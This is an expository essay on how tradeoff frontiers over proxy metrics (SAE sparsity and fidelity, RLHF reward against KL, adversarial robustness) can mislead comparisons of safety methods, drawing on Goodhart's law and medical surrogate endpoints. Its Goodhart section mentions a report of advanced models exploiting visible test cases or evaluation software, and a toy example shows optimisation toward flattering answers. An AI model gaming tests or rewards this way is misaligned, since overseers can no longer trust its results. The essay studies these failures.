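# When tradeoff frontiers on proxy metrics mislead comparisons of safety methods

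## What is a tradeoff frontier, and how is it used to compare safety methods?

A tradeoff frontier is a curve that shows how much of one desirable quantity a method must give up to gain more of another. Car makers draw such curves for power against fuel economy. Machine learning researchers use them to compare methods for making AI systems safer or easier to understand. They choose two quantities, plot what each method achieves at several settings, and prefer the method with the better curve. The two quantities are usually proxy metrics, which are easy to measure and stand in for performance on the downstream task. The downstream task is the use that a method's designers have in mind, such as detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

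The curve and the quality that users care about can disagree. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually judge it by how few directions it uses (sparsity) and how well the sum reproduces the original (fidelity). Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a variant with dictionaries nested inside one another. At equal sparsity it explained 70% of the variance in a model's activations, against 72% for a rival design, BatchTopK, so on the usual plot it loses. Yet when they checked how often a unit for a general concept, such as "begins with E", goes silent on words it ought to cover, the Matryoshka SAE had a rate of 0.05 and BatchTopK one of 0.49. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025),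 in *SAEBench*, a benchmark with eight metrics, also found Matryoshka SAEs behind on the curve and ahead on several tests of whether an SAE separates concepts cleanly. (The two papers share authors and many of the same SAEs, so this is not an independent replication.)

### Sweeps, dominance and operating points

Two hypothetical methods, A and B, are designed to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Each method has three settings, and an experimenter scores each setting from 0 to 100 on usefulness and on safety.

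| Dial position | A: usefulness | A: safety | B: usefulness | B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 40 | 92 | 45 |
| Middle | 80 | 60 | 84 | 62 |
| High | 65 | 70 | 70 | 75 |

Trying each position in turn is called a setting sweep. The tradeoff frontier is the curve through the best combinations of scores the sweep finds, so a poor setting does not count against a method. If A had a fourth position scoring 75 and 55, that point would lie inside A's curve, and there would be no reason to choose it, because the middle position is better on both axes.

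In the table, B dominates A, meaning that for every position of A, B has one that is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. Papers often call the curve a Pareto frontier and call a method that moves it outward a Pareto improvement.

Comparing single points can make the worse method look better. Suppose A's developers publish only the result at their high setting and compare it with B's result at its middle setting. A scores 70 on safety and B scores 62, so A looks safer, but only because its setting was higher. With B also at its high setting, B beats A on both axes. This is the main reason to plot whole curves.

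Still, a user has to pick one setting, the operating point. A company that cannot accept usefulness below 80 would run either method at its middle position, where B leads in safety by two points rather than the five it leads by at either end. Curves can also cross. If B's high position had scored 60 and 69, A would win at that end, neither method would dominate, and the choice would depend on where the company meant to operate. Even a method that dominates completely is guaranteed to do at least as well on the task only if the task's value depends solely on the two numbers on the axes and never falls as either improves.

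### Reward against KL divergence

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then have it write pairs of answers to the same prompts, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to score answers based on those preferences. Under the common Bradley–Terry formula, people should choose each of two equally scored answers half the time, and should choose an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other about 88% of the time. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often PPO, adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

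The reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained on its score alone may come to exploit its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence.

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. To estimate it, an experimenter samples answers from the trained model, divides each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. Zero means the distribution hasn't changed, and 1 nat means the sampled answers are, on geometric average, about 2.7 times as likely under the trained model as under the starting one.

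The coefficient β controls the tradeoff. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, while a small one, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, "permits more aggressive reward optimization". A perfect optimiser multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one answer's reward is 2 points higher than another's, its odds against that answer are multiplied by about 7 when β is 1 and by about 55 when β is 0.5.

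Running the procedure at several settings gives a curve of reward against KL, and the better method achieves more reward at the same KL. Rafailov and colleagues used 22 training runs for their comparison and scored the models after every 100 steps. They noted that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily desirable if it comes with a much higher KL, so comparing reward alone would be unfair.

Recent papers still use this plot. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, support a new training method partly by showing that its curve dominates those of its rivals on three datasets. But they measured its KL from a blend of the starting model and the current one, so its horizontal axis does not quite match the rivals'. Sometimes a sweep does not show a clear difference between methods. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots a new algorithm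 against PPO and attributes most of the difference between the curves to noise.

These metrics are proxies for how helpful and harmless people find a model in ordinary use. The reward estimates this, and KL roughly indicates how much training has made that estimate less reliable.

### Accuracy against robustness

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph it would otherwise label correctly by making small, carefully chosen changes to the pixel values that a person wouldn't notice. Adversarial training is the leading defence. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, write its objective as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. For each training image, the maximisation finds the change within a fixed perturbation budget that most increases the network's error. The minimisation then adjusts the network to reduce its error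 on the changed images.

The budget, written ε, caps the size of the change. At the common value of 8/255, each colour value of a pixel may change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Nobody can try every allowed change, so the inner search is approximate. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the error and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

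One axis of the plot is clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. The other is robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under the worst allowed perturbation, which researchers estimate by running attacks such as PGD or the stronger collection AutoAttack. Gains in robustness usually cost clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Wang and Liu list these figures for three established methods:

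| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 64.83 |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 63.65 |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 62.32 |

Neither PGD training nor TRADES dominates the other. Both dominate MART, but PGD training's lead over MART in robust accuracy is only 0.04 of a point, which is too small to rely on. Each method is also shown at only one setting. Varying the training budget, or the weight that TRADES puts on robustness, would turn each point into a curve. The last column ranks PGD training against TRADES by treating one point of clean accuracy as worth exactly one point of robust accuracy. That weighting is a value judgment, though it may suit some users.

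The downstream use here is a deployed classifier, such as one that screens uploaded images. People who want to fool it don't have to stay within any set budget.

### Sparsity against fidelity

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than they have neurons. The leading explanation is that they store concepts as overlapping directions, which would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these directions.

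Its encoder takes the activations at one place in the model, typically a list of some thousands of numbers, and computes from them a much longer list, nearly all zeros. Each entry in the long list is a latent, one unit of the dictionary, which ideally corresponds to one concept. The decoder multiplies every active latent by its own direction in the dictionary and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained theirs to minimise

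reconstruction loss + λ × number of active latents,

where the reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token (a word or piece of a word), so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. For fidelity they used two measures. One compares the activations directly and asks how much of their variance the SAE leaves unexplained. For the other they spliced the rebuilt activations into the language model and recorded how much worse it became at predicting text.

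Researchers trace the curve by training SAEs at several values of λ or with several L0 targets. Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs, with 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 active latents per token. Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone with a new design to train several SAEs across an L0 range of 20 to 200, along with directly comparable baselines. Many test scores change with sparsity in any design, so comparing one SAE at an L0 of 30 with another at 120 may mostly measure the difference in sparsity.

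The choice of operating point then depends on the purpose. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which accompanied a public release of SAEs for the company's Gemma 3 models, recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people looking for latents connected with a particular behaviour.

The tasks that motivate the plot, according to Lieberum and colleagues, include detecting and fixing hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous agents. Neither axis measures success at these tasks, such as whether a hallucination is caught, but both are plausibly related to it. A person can inspect forty active latents more easily than four thousand, and an explanation that rebuilds the activations poorly has left something out.

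### Why researchers use proxies

Proxy metrics such as L0 and KL are appealing partly because researchers can compute them automatically, repeat the measurements and compare them across laboratories. Karvonen and colleagues required every test in their benchmark to finish within one to two hours per SAE so that people could try ideas quickly. Human judgment is slower and less consistent. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare their model's summaries with those of a PPO-trained model, two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time. One of the study's three comparisons had no repeat judgments because there were too few raters.

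The harder problem is that nobody has the right answers to check against. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the observation that no universally good reward function for chatbots exists, so the reward is always a proxy. Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model to compare with an SAE's dictionary either, which is why, according to Karvonen and colleagues, researchers train on sparsity and fidelity instead. In adversarial training, the test images do have correct labels, but nobody knows the worst perturbation. A failed attack doesn't show that every other attack would fail, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

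When experimenters can measure the true reward, it is usually because they set up the task to make that possible. Rafailov and colleagues could plot true reward against KL because their task was to write positive film reviews and they let a sentiment classifier define "positive". They had no such function for summaries and dialogue, so they measured win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

Tradeoff frontiers are also easy to plot, an advantage that papers mention less often. In RLHF and SAE training, the two axes are the two terms of the training objective, so the plot takes almost no extra work. It shows how well a method optimises that objective, which is worth knowing but is a narrower question than how useful the method is.

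### Why the winner matters

Few groups can afford to train SAEs on every layer of a large model, so most researchers use SAEs that someone else has released, and whoever releases them has to choose a design. The first Gemma Scope contained more than 400 SAEs and used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues focused on one design, JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Their stated reasons were that earlier work had shown it to be "a slight Pareto improvement" over the alternatives and that it lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

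He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, cited that small improvement, along with Gemma Scope's good results in practice, when they adopted JumpReLU for their suite for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A worse tradeoff can also lead later work to leave a method out. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) compares JumpReLU with other designs on a range of metrics but omits a similar one called ProLU, because earlier work had found its reconstructions less faithful at a given sparsity. ProLU may well be worse on the other metrics too, but *Jumping Ahead* could not show this without including it.

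*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception. Google DeepMind kept JumpReLU, again for its slight Pareto improvement and also because it makes it easy to penalise latents that fire too often. But they added a version of Matryoshka training, citing its record of reducing the fault in which general latents fail to fire on cases they should cover. Matryoshka training had lowered explained variance by about two points in Bussmann and colleagues' work.

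## When does winning on the proxies imply winning on the task?

When Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training, it had other tests to weigh against the slightly worse curve. A developer who has only the plot needs to know when that is enough to choose between methods. A short proof gives a sufficient condition, and most of the ways real comparisons go wrong involve the failure of one of its assumptions.

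### The dominance condition

Let x and y be the two plotted quantities, with signs chosen so that higher is better for both (KL divergence and L0 are therefore negated). Suppose a method's value on the downstream task is f(x, y), where f is the same for every method and never decreases when x or y increases.

Suppose method A dominates method B, and let (x₁, y₁) be the scores of B's best setting for the task. Then A has a setting with scores (x₂, y₂), where x₂ ≥ x₁ and y₂ ≥ y₁. Since f never falls as either score rises, f(x₂, y₂) ≥ f(x₁, y₁). So A at its best setting is worth at least as much on the task as B at its best. If f strictly rises with each score, A is worth more, because dominance also means that A's setting is better on at least one of the two.

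We don't need to know f for this to work. A customer who cares mostly about safety and one who cares mostly about usefulness should both choose A. Without dominance, that agreement disappears. If B has a setting that no setting of A matches on both axes, then a customer whose minimum requirements are exactly that setting's two scores can use B but not A.

The proof concerns true values at the settings people will use. A plot shows estimates at the settings someone happened to test.

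### Where the condition fails

Proxy metrics can omit a relevant quantity. Suppose a company is choosing between two ways of training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Using English test prompts, it plots the share of harmless requests the chatbot answers well against the share of dangerous requests it refuses. It doesn't measure refusals in other languages.

Out of every 1,000 real requests, 900 are harmless, 60 are dangerous and in English, and 40 are dangerous and in another language. The company gains one point for each harmless request answered well and loses five for each dangerous request answered.

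| Method and setting | Harmless, answered well | Dangerous English, refused | Dangerous other, refused (not plotted) | Value on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 92% | 50% | 20% | 518 |
| A, middle | 86% | 70% | 30% | 544 |
| A, high | 74% | 85% | 40% | 501 |
| B, low | 90% | 45% | 45% | 535 |
| B, middle | 84% | 65% | 60% | 571 |
| B, high | 70% | 80% | 75% | 520 |

A dominates B on the plot because it is ahead on both axes at every setting. But B is worth more at all three settings when each harmless request answered well counts as 1 and each dangerous request answered counts as −5. At the middle setting, A answers 774 harmless requests well and 46 dangerous ones (18 in English and 28 in other languages), so it is worth 774 − 5 × 46 = 544. B answers 756 harmless requests well and 37 dangerous ones, so it is worth 756 − 5 × 37 = 571.

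How much the omission matters depends on the deployment. With these numbers, A would be the better choice if fewer than about a quarter of dangerous requests came in other languages. The omission would also do no harm if the missing quantity could be predicted from the plotted ones in the same way for both methods, for example if refusal rates were always ten points lower in other languages than in English. The plot can mislead when the methods differ in something it doesn't show, as the Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries differed in how often their general latents failed to activate.

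**The same score can mean different things for different methods.** Two chatbots may both refuse 70% of dangerous test prompts, one because its training made it sensitive to dangerous content and the other because it responds to phrases common in the test set. The same 70% then predicts different behaviour in use, so no single f fits both. Sometimes the measurement itself differs between methods, as it did on He, Qu and colleagues' KL axis.

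Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it. Suppose an evaluator measures 55% for classifier A and 50% for classifier B, but a stronger attack would reduce them to 35% and 48%. Both measurements are valid upper limits, yet they rank the classifiers in the wrong order. Running the same attacks on both doesn't fix this, since an attack may work better against one design than the other. To establish that one classifier is more robust, the evaluator would need a guaranteed minimum for its robust accuracy that exceeds the other's measured figure.

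A method may lead across the range its developers tested but trail at the settings a customer would use. An SAE design's lead at an L0 of 200 matters little to someone who will use an L0 of 40. Summary figures such as the area under a curve have the same weakness, because they include settings nobody would choose.

PGD training's lead over MART in robust accuracy is four of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 0.04 percentage points. That is much smaller than the standard error from sampling alone, which is about half a percentage point for an accuracy near 47% on a test of that size. Testing both methods on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but retraining either one from a different random start would add more variation.

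Building a frontier can make the noise worse, because it selects points partly for their lucky measurement errors. If a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, each measured with a standard error of half a point, the best-scoring one will look about 0.9 points better than it is, on average. With five settings, the average overestimate is about 0.6 points. A team that tunes its own method more than the baselines therefore gains an advantage even if the tuning doesn't improve the method.

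Many papers give readers no way to check whether a difference in results could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluating language models, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Goodhart's law

The proof also assumes that f never falls as a proxy improves. Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt this assumption. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. They imagine a decision-maker who cannot observe the goal G and accepts only options whose measured score M is above a threshold.

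In *regressional* Goodhart, the score is the goal plus random noise, so options with very high scores tend to have been lucky as well as good. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an option that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same four mechanisms, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. It treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to handle, since a decision-maker can discount high scores using Bayes' rule. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure escapes the effect entirely, but options with higher scores are still better on average.

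That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, M = G + error, and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. Roughly, this is because a moderately high score may reflect real quality, but an enormous one almost certainly reflects an enormous error.

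*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches options unlike those on which the proxy was checked. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two kinds. In the first, a simplified model fits well over the observed range but badly beyond it, as when someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship. In the second, the relationship itself changes, as the one between altitude and wind speed does above the atmospheric boundary layer. Checking the proxy on ordinary cases gives little warning of either problem.

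*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to act on the system. Scores on two school tests may agree well because both reflect what students know. If a teacher then drills general test-taking skills, both scores can rise while agreeing less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how the same thing could happen to a chatbot. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it would produce longer answers that are no better.

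In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart to be expected, and warns that its results might not hold for more capable ones. By 2026, Ulurmak and Kurban could cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on advanced models that exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of completing their tasks.

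The four labels are easy to apply too freely. Ulurmak and Kurban call them "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because a falling task score looks much the same whichever mechanism caused it. Anyone who blames extremal Goodhart should be able to show that the proxy worked in the ordinary range and failed outside it.

### Training on a proxy and choosing by one

Much of the writing on Goodhart's law concerns a single system under heavy optimisation. A researcher who uses a tradeoff plot to pick one method from perhaps five or ten is optimising less heavily. In the regressional model, this is fairly safe. If there are ten methods and the noise has the same variance as true quality, picking the top scorer gives, on average, 71% of the improvement over a random pick that picking the best method would give. Choosing a method also doesn't change it, whereas training changes a model and can break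 the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

The methods on the plot have already been trained, often on the plotted quantities themselves, which pushes each of them towards a good position. A method can get ahead by achieving more of what the proxy stands for or by exploiting the proxy's errors more thoroughly, and the curve looks the same either way. Researchers who need a better curve to publish also have a reason to keep adjusting a design until it wins, which further optimises for the proxies across the field.

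A proxy can track task performance as one method's settings change, yet still rank different methods incorrectly. Increasing a setting may improve both the proxy score and task performance, even though the method with the highest proxy score is the worst on the task. Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades because they often have to compare treatments before they know which one helps patients live longer.

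### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome that matters, such as death. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict test for them. A variable should count as a surrogate only if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for a treatment effect on the true endpoint. The main requirement is

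rate of the true endpoint, given the surrogate and the treatment = rate of the true endpoint, given the surrogate alone.

In words, once a doctor knows how a patient's surrogate has developed, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the estimate of the patient's risk. The surrogate must also carry some information about that risk, and its good and bad effects must not cancel exactly. The displayed equation plays the same role as the assumption in the dominance proof that f is the same function for every method and depends only on the plotted quantities.

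A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular comparisons. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, since those affect heart disease by another route. The requirement is demanding even within one field. Suppose researchers comparing screening programmes want to use a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death. They must define "advanced" broadly enough that women without the diagnosis have very little risk of dying from the disease, but narrowly enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many surrogates would qualify.

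A trial of heart-rhythm drugs published the same year showed how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. Among heart attack survivors, frequent extra beats from the ventricles are a risk factor for sudden death, and several drugs suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats were suppressed to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, which Journal Watch summarised, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on a placebo had died.

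Every patient in this comparison had already responded to a drug on the surrogate, so a failure to suppress the extra beats does not explain the deaths. If the beats were merely a harmless sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have left the death rate unchanged, so that does not explain the deaths either. The drugs must also have changed something that raised the risk and that the count of extra beats did not capture, which is an omitted quantity in the terms of the dominance proof.

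Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate correlates with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the rhythm drugs as its example and notes that the usual tests of a surrogate cannot fully rule out the paradox.

Reversals as dramatic as the one in CAST are extreme. More often, an improvement in the surrogate predicts little about the final outcome. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) separate two questions that are easy to confuse: whether patients with a better surrogate do better, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final outcome more. Answering the second question takes several randomised trials, each giving one estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate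 and one of its effect on the final outcome.

Their main example is breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery. Some patients have no detectable tumour left at surgery, which doctors call a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But a treatment's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation between trials in its effect on relapse or death (confidence interval 0% to 25%). Critics objected that the 12 trials were too few and compared very different treatments. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact figure, but the association among patients still isn't evidence about the effects of treatments.

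Buyse and colleagues also describe a surrogate that worked. In 8 trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, with 21,480 patients, the effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. (The analysis left out one outlying trial.) Using disease-free survival instead might halve the time before such a trial can be analysed. But a surrogate can become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the corresponding figure was 98% in an analysis of 10 trials from a time when patients had few options after their first treatment failed, but 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the spread of effective follow-up treatments may weaken such a relationship, and they warn that a drug with a new mechanism may not follow the pattern of older ones.

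Comparing safety methods is like comparing treatments. Researchers have to measure several methods on both the proxies and the task, even if one method's settings with better proxy scores also do better on the task. A new kind of method may need its own check.

### How often does the proxy pick the better method?

Once several methods have a proxy score and a task score, the simplest check is whether the two scores put the methods in the same order. Kendall's tau measures this by going through every pair of methods. A pair is concordant if the method with the higher proxy score also has the higher task score, and discordant if it has the lower one. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* gives the formula

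tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant. Let p be the share that is concordant. Then tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and so

p = (1 + tau) / 2.

If Kendall's tau between the proxy and the task is known, the chance that the proxy picks the better of two methods drawn at random from the set is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.30 gives 65%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 16 methods there are 120 pairs, so the proxy orders 78 of them correctly and 42 wrongly. Even a tau of 0.80, which most people would call strong agreement, leaves one pair in ten in the wrong order. When there are ties, the usual formula for tau has a different denominator, and the conversion is no longer exact. Spearman's rho, the other common measure of rank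 agreement, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks and has no equally simple conversion.

A tau from a handful of methods is weak evidence. Abdi (2007), in *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, describes two experts who rank four wines and disagree about only one of the six pairs. Their tau is 0.67, but two random orders would agree at least that well 17% of the time. With four items, only perfect agreement passes the conventional 5% test. With ten items, passing requires a tau of about 0.47. A tau of 0.30 among 16 methods just misses the 5% level under the approximation Abdi gives for larger sets.

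Tau also treats all pairs alike. A proxy with 65% accuracy might be reliable when two methods are far apart and useless when they are close, which is often when researchers most need it. Tau's value also depends on what counts as an item. Suppose an experimenter trains four SAE designs at five sparsity levels each and ranks all 20 SAEs together. Of the 190 pairs, only 30 compare two designs at the same sparsity level. The other 160 differ in sparsity, so a high tau could mostly reflect that both scores change with L0.

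## What does a reward-versus-KL curve measure?

In reinforcement learning, a language model's policy is its rule for choosing answers, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. For a fixed starting policy and a fixed reward model, there is a best possible curve of average reward against KL divergence from the starting policy. This curve is the limit for every method trained on that reward model. A method that gets closer to it optimises the reward more efficiently, but that isn't evidence that the reward model scores answers correctly.

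### The best possible curve

Let π₀ be the starting policy and r(y) the reward for an answer y. For a given penalty coefficient β, define the tilted policy as

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Putting this definition into the formula for KL divergence and rearranging gives, for any policy π,

average reward of π − β × KL(π from π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π from π*).

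The left-hand side is the quantity that RLHF maximises. On the right, β log Z is the same for every π, and the KL divergence from π* is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. So the tilted policy π* is the only maximiser. It also earns the most reward possible for its KL, because a policy with more reward and no more KL would score higher on the left-hand side. Lowering β traces out the whole curve.

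*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves this. It also shows that if a policy's KL divergence from the reference model is no greater than that of π*, and its reward is at most ε lower, then its KL divergence from π* is at most ε/β. Two methods that come close to the best curve at the same KL therefore produce nearly the same policy, including any bad behavior that the reward model encourages.

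Suppose a model gives a plain answer 80% of the time, a careful answer 10% and a flattering answer 10%. The reward model gives these answers scores of 0, 2 and 3, but their true values to users are 0, 2 and 0.

| Policy | Plain | Careful | Flattering | KL (nats) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 53% | 18% | 29% | 0.20 | 1.24 | 0.36 |
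| Tilted, β = 1 | 23% | 21% | 57% | 0.85 | 2.12 | 0.42 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 2% | 12% | 87% | 1.82 | 2.83 | 0.23 |
| Off the curve | 36% | 60% | 4% | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.20 |

The tilted policies are perfectly optimised, yet their true value rises and then falls almost back to where it began. The last policy looks much worse on the plot, since a tilted policy could reach the same reward at a KL of 0.25 nats. But its true value is nearly three times the highest on the curve. If the reward model is corrected to score flattery at 0, the last policy is the best policy for its KL. A better optimiser using the original scores would not have found it.

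When the plotted reward is the true one, as in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review task, a higher curve does mean a better result for the same KL.

The general shape of the curve also depends little on the training method. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that if rewards under the starting policy have tails no thicker than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than σ × √(2 × KL), however it was trained. With σ = 1, for example, the gain is at most 2 points of reward at a KL of 2 nats, and at most 4 points at 8 nats.

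### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Its KL divergence has a simple formula. Rank the possible answers by reward from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that an answer from the starting policy is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the chosen answers. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n,

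KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

The formula is only an upper bound on the KL, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation assumes the n draws never tie, which fails if the model can write the same answer twice. Their example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most make the better answer certain, so the KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Even at n = 4, the true KL is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

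If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is negligible for long answers, which are almost never repeated word for word, but not for yes-or-no questions. According to Mroueh, the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible answers, no two have the same reward, and the rewards follow a continuous distribution without gaps. When these conditions fail, a plot that uses the formula can put best-of-n too far to the right, overstating the KL it needs to reach a given reward. Beirami and colleagues propose a more accurate estimate based on how likely the chosen answer was under the starting policy.

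Best-of-n often beats far more elaborate methods on the plot. Yang and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified model that chooses each token independently and earns a reward that adds up over tokens. As answers get longer, best-of-n with n = exp(KL budget) approaches the tilted policy. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to models whose tokens depend on earlier ones, showing that the KL divergence per token between the two policies tends to zero. On this account, best-of-n does well because it is already close to the best possible tradeoff between reward and KL. However, the number of answers it must generate grows exponentially with the KL budget, reaching about 22,000 per prompt at 10 nats.

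### Rewards that rise and then fall

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published the classic measurements of how far a reward model can be trusted under optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They scored pairs of answers with this model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and checked the results with the gold model.

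The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and β is not the penalty coefficient from earlier. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain would peak at a KL of 4 nats, or about n = 147, and fall to zero at 16 nats. In general, the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

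Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results up to n = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict results up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small KL.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL.

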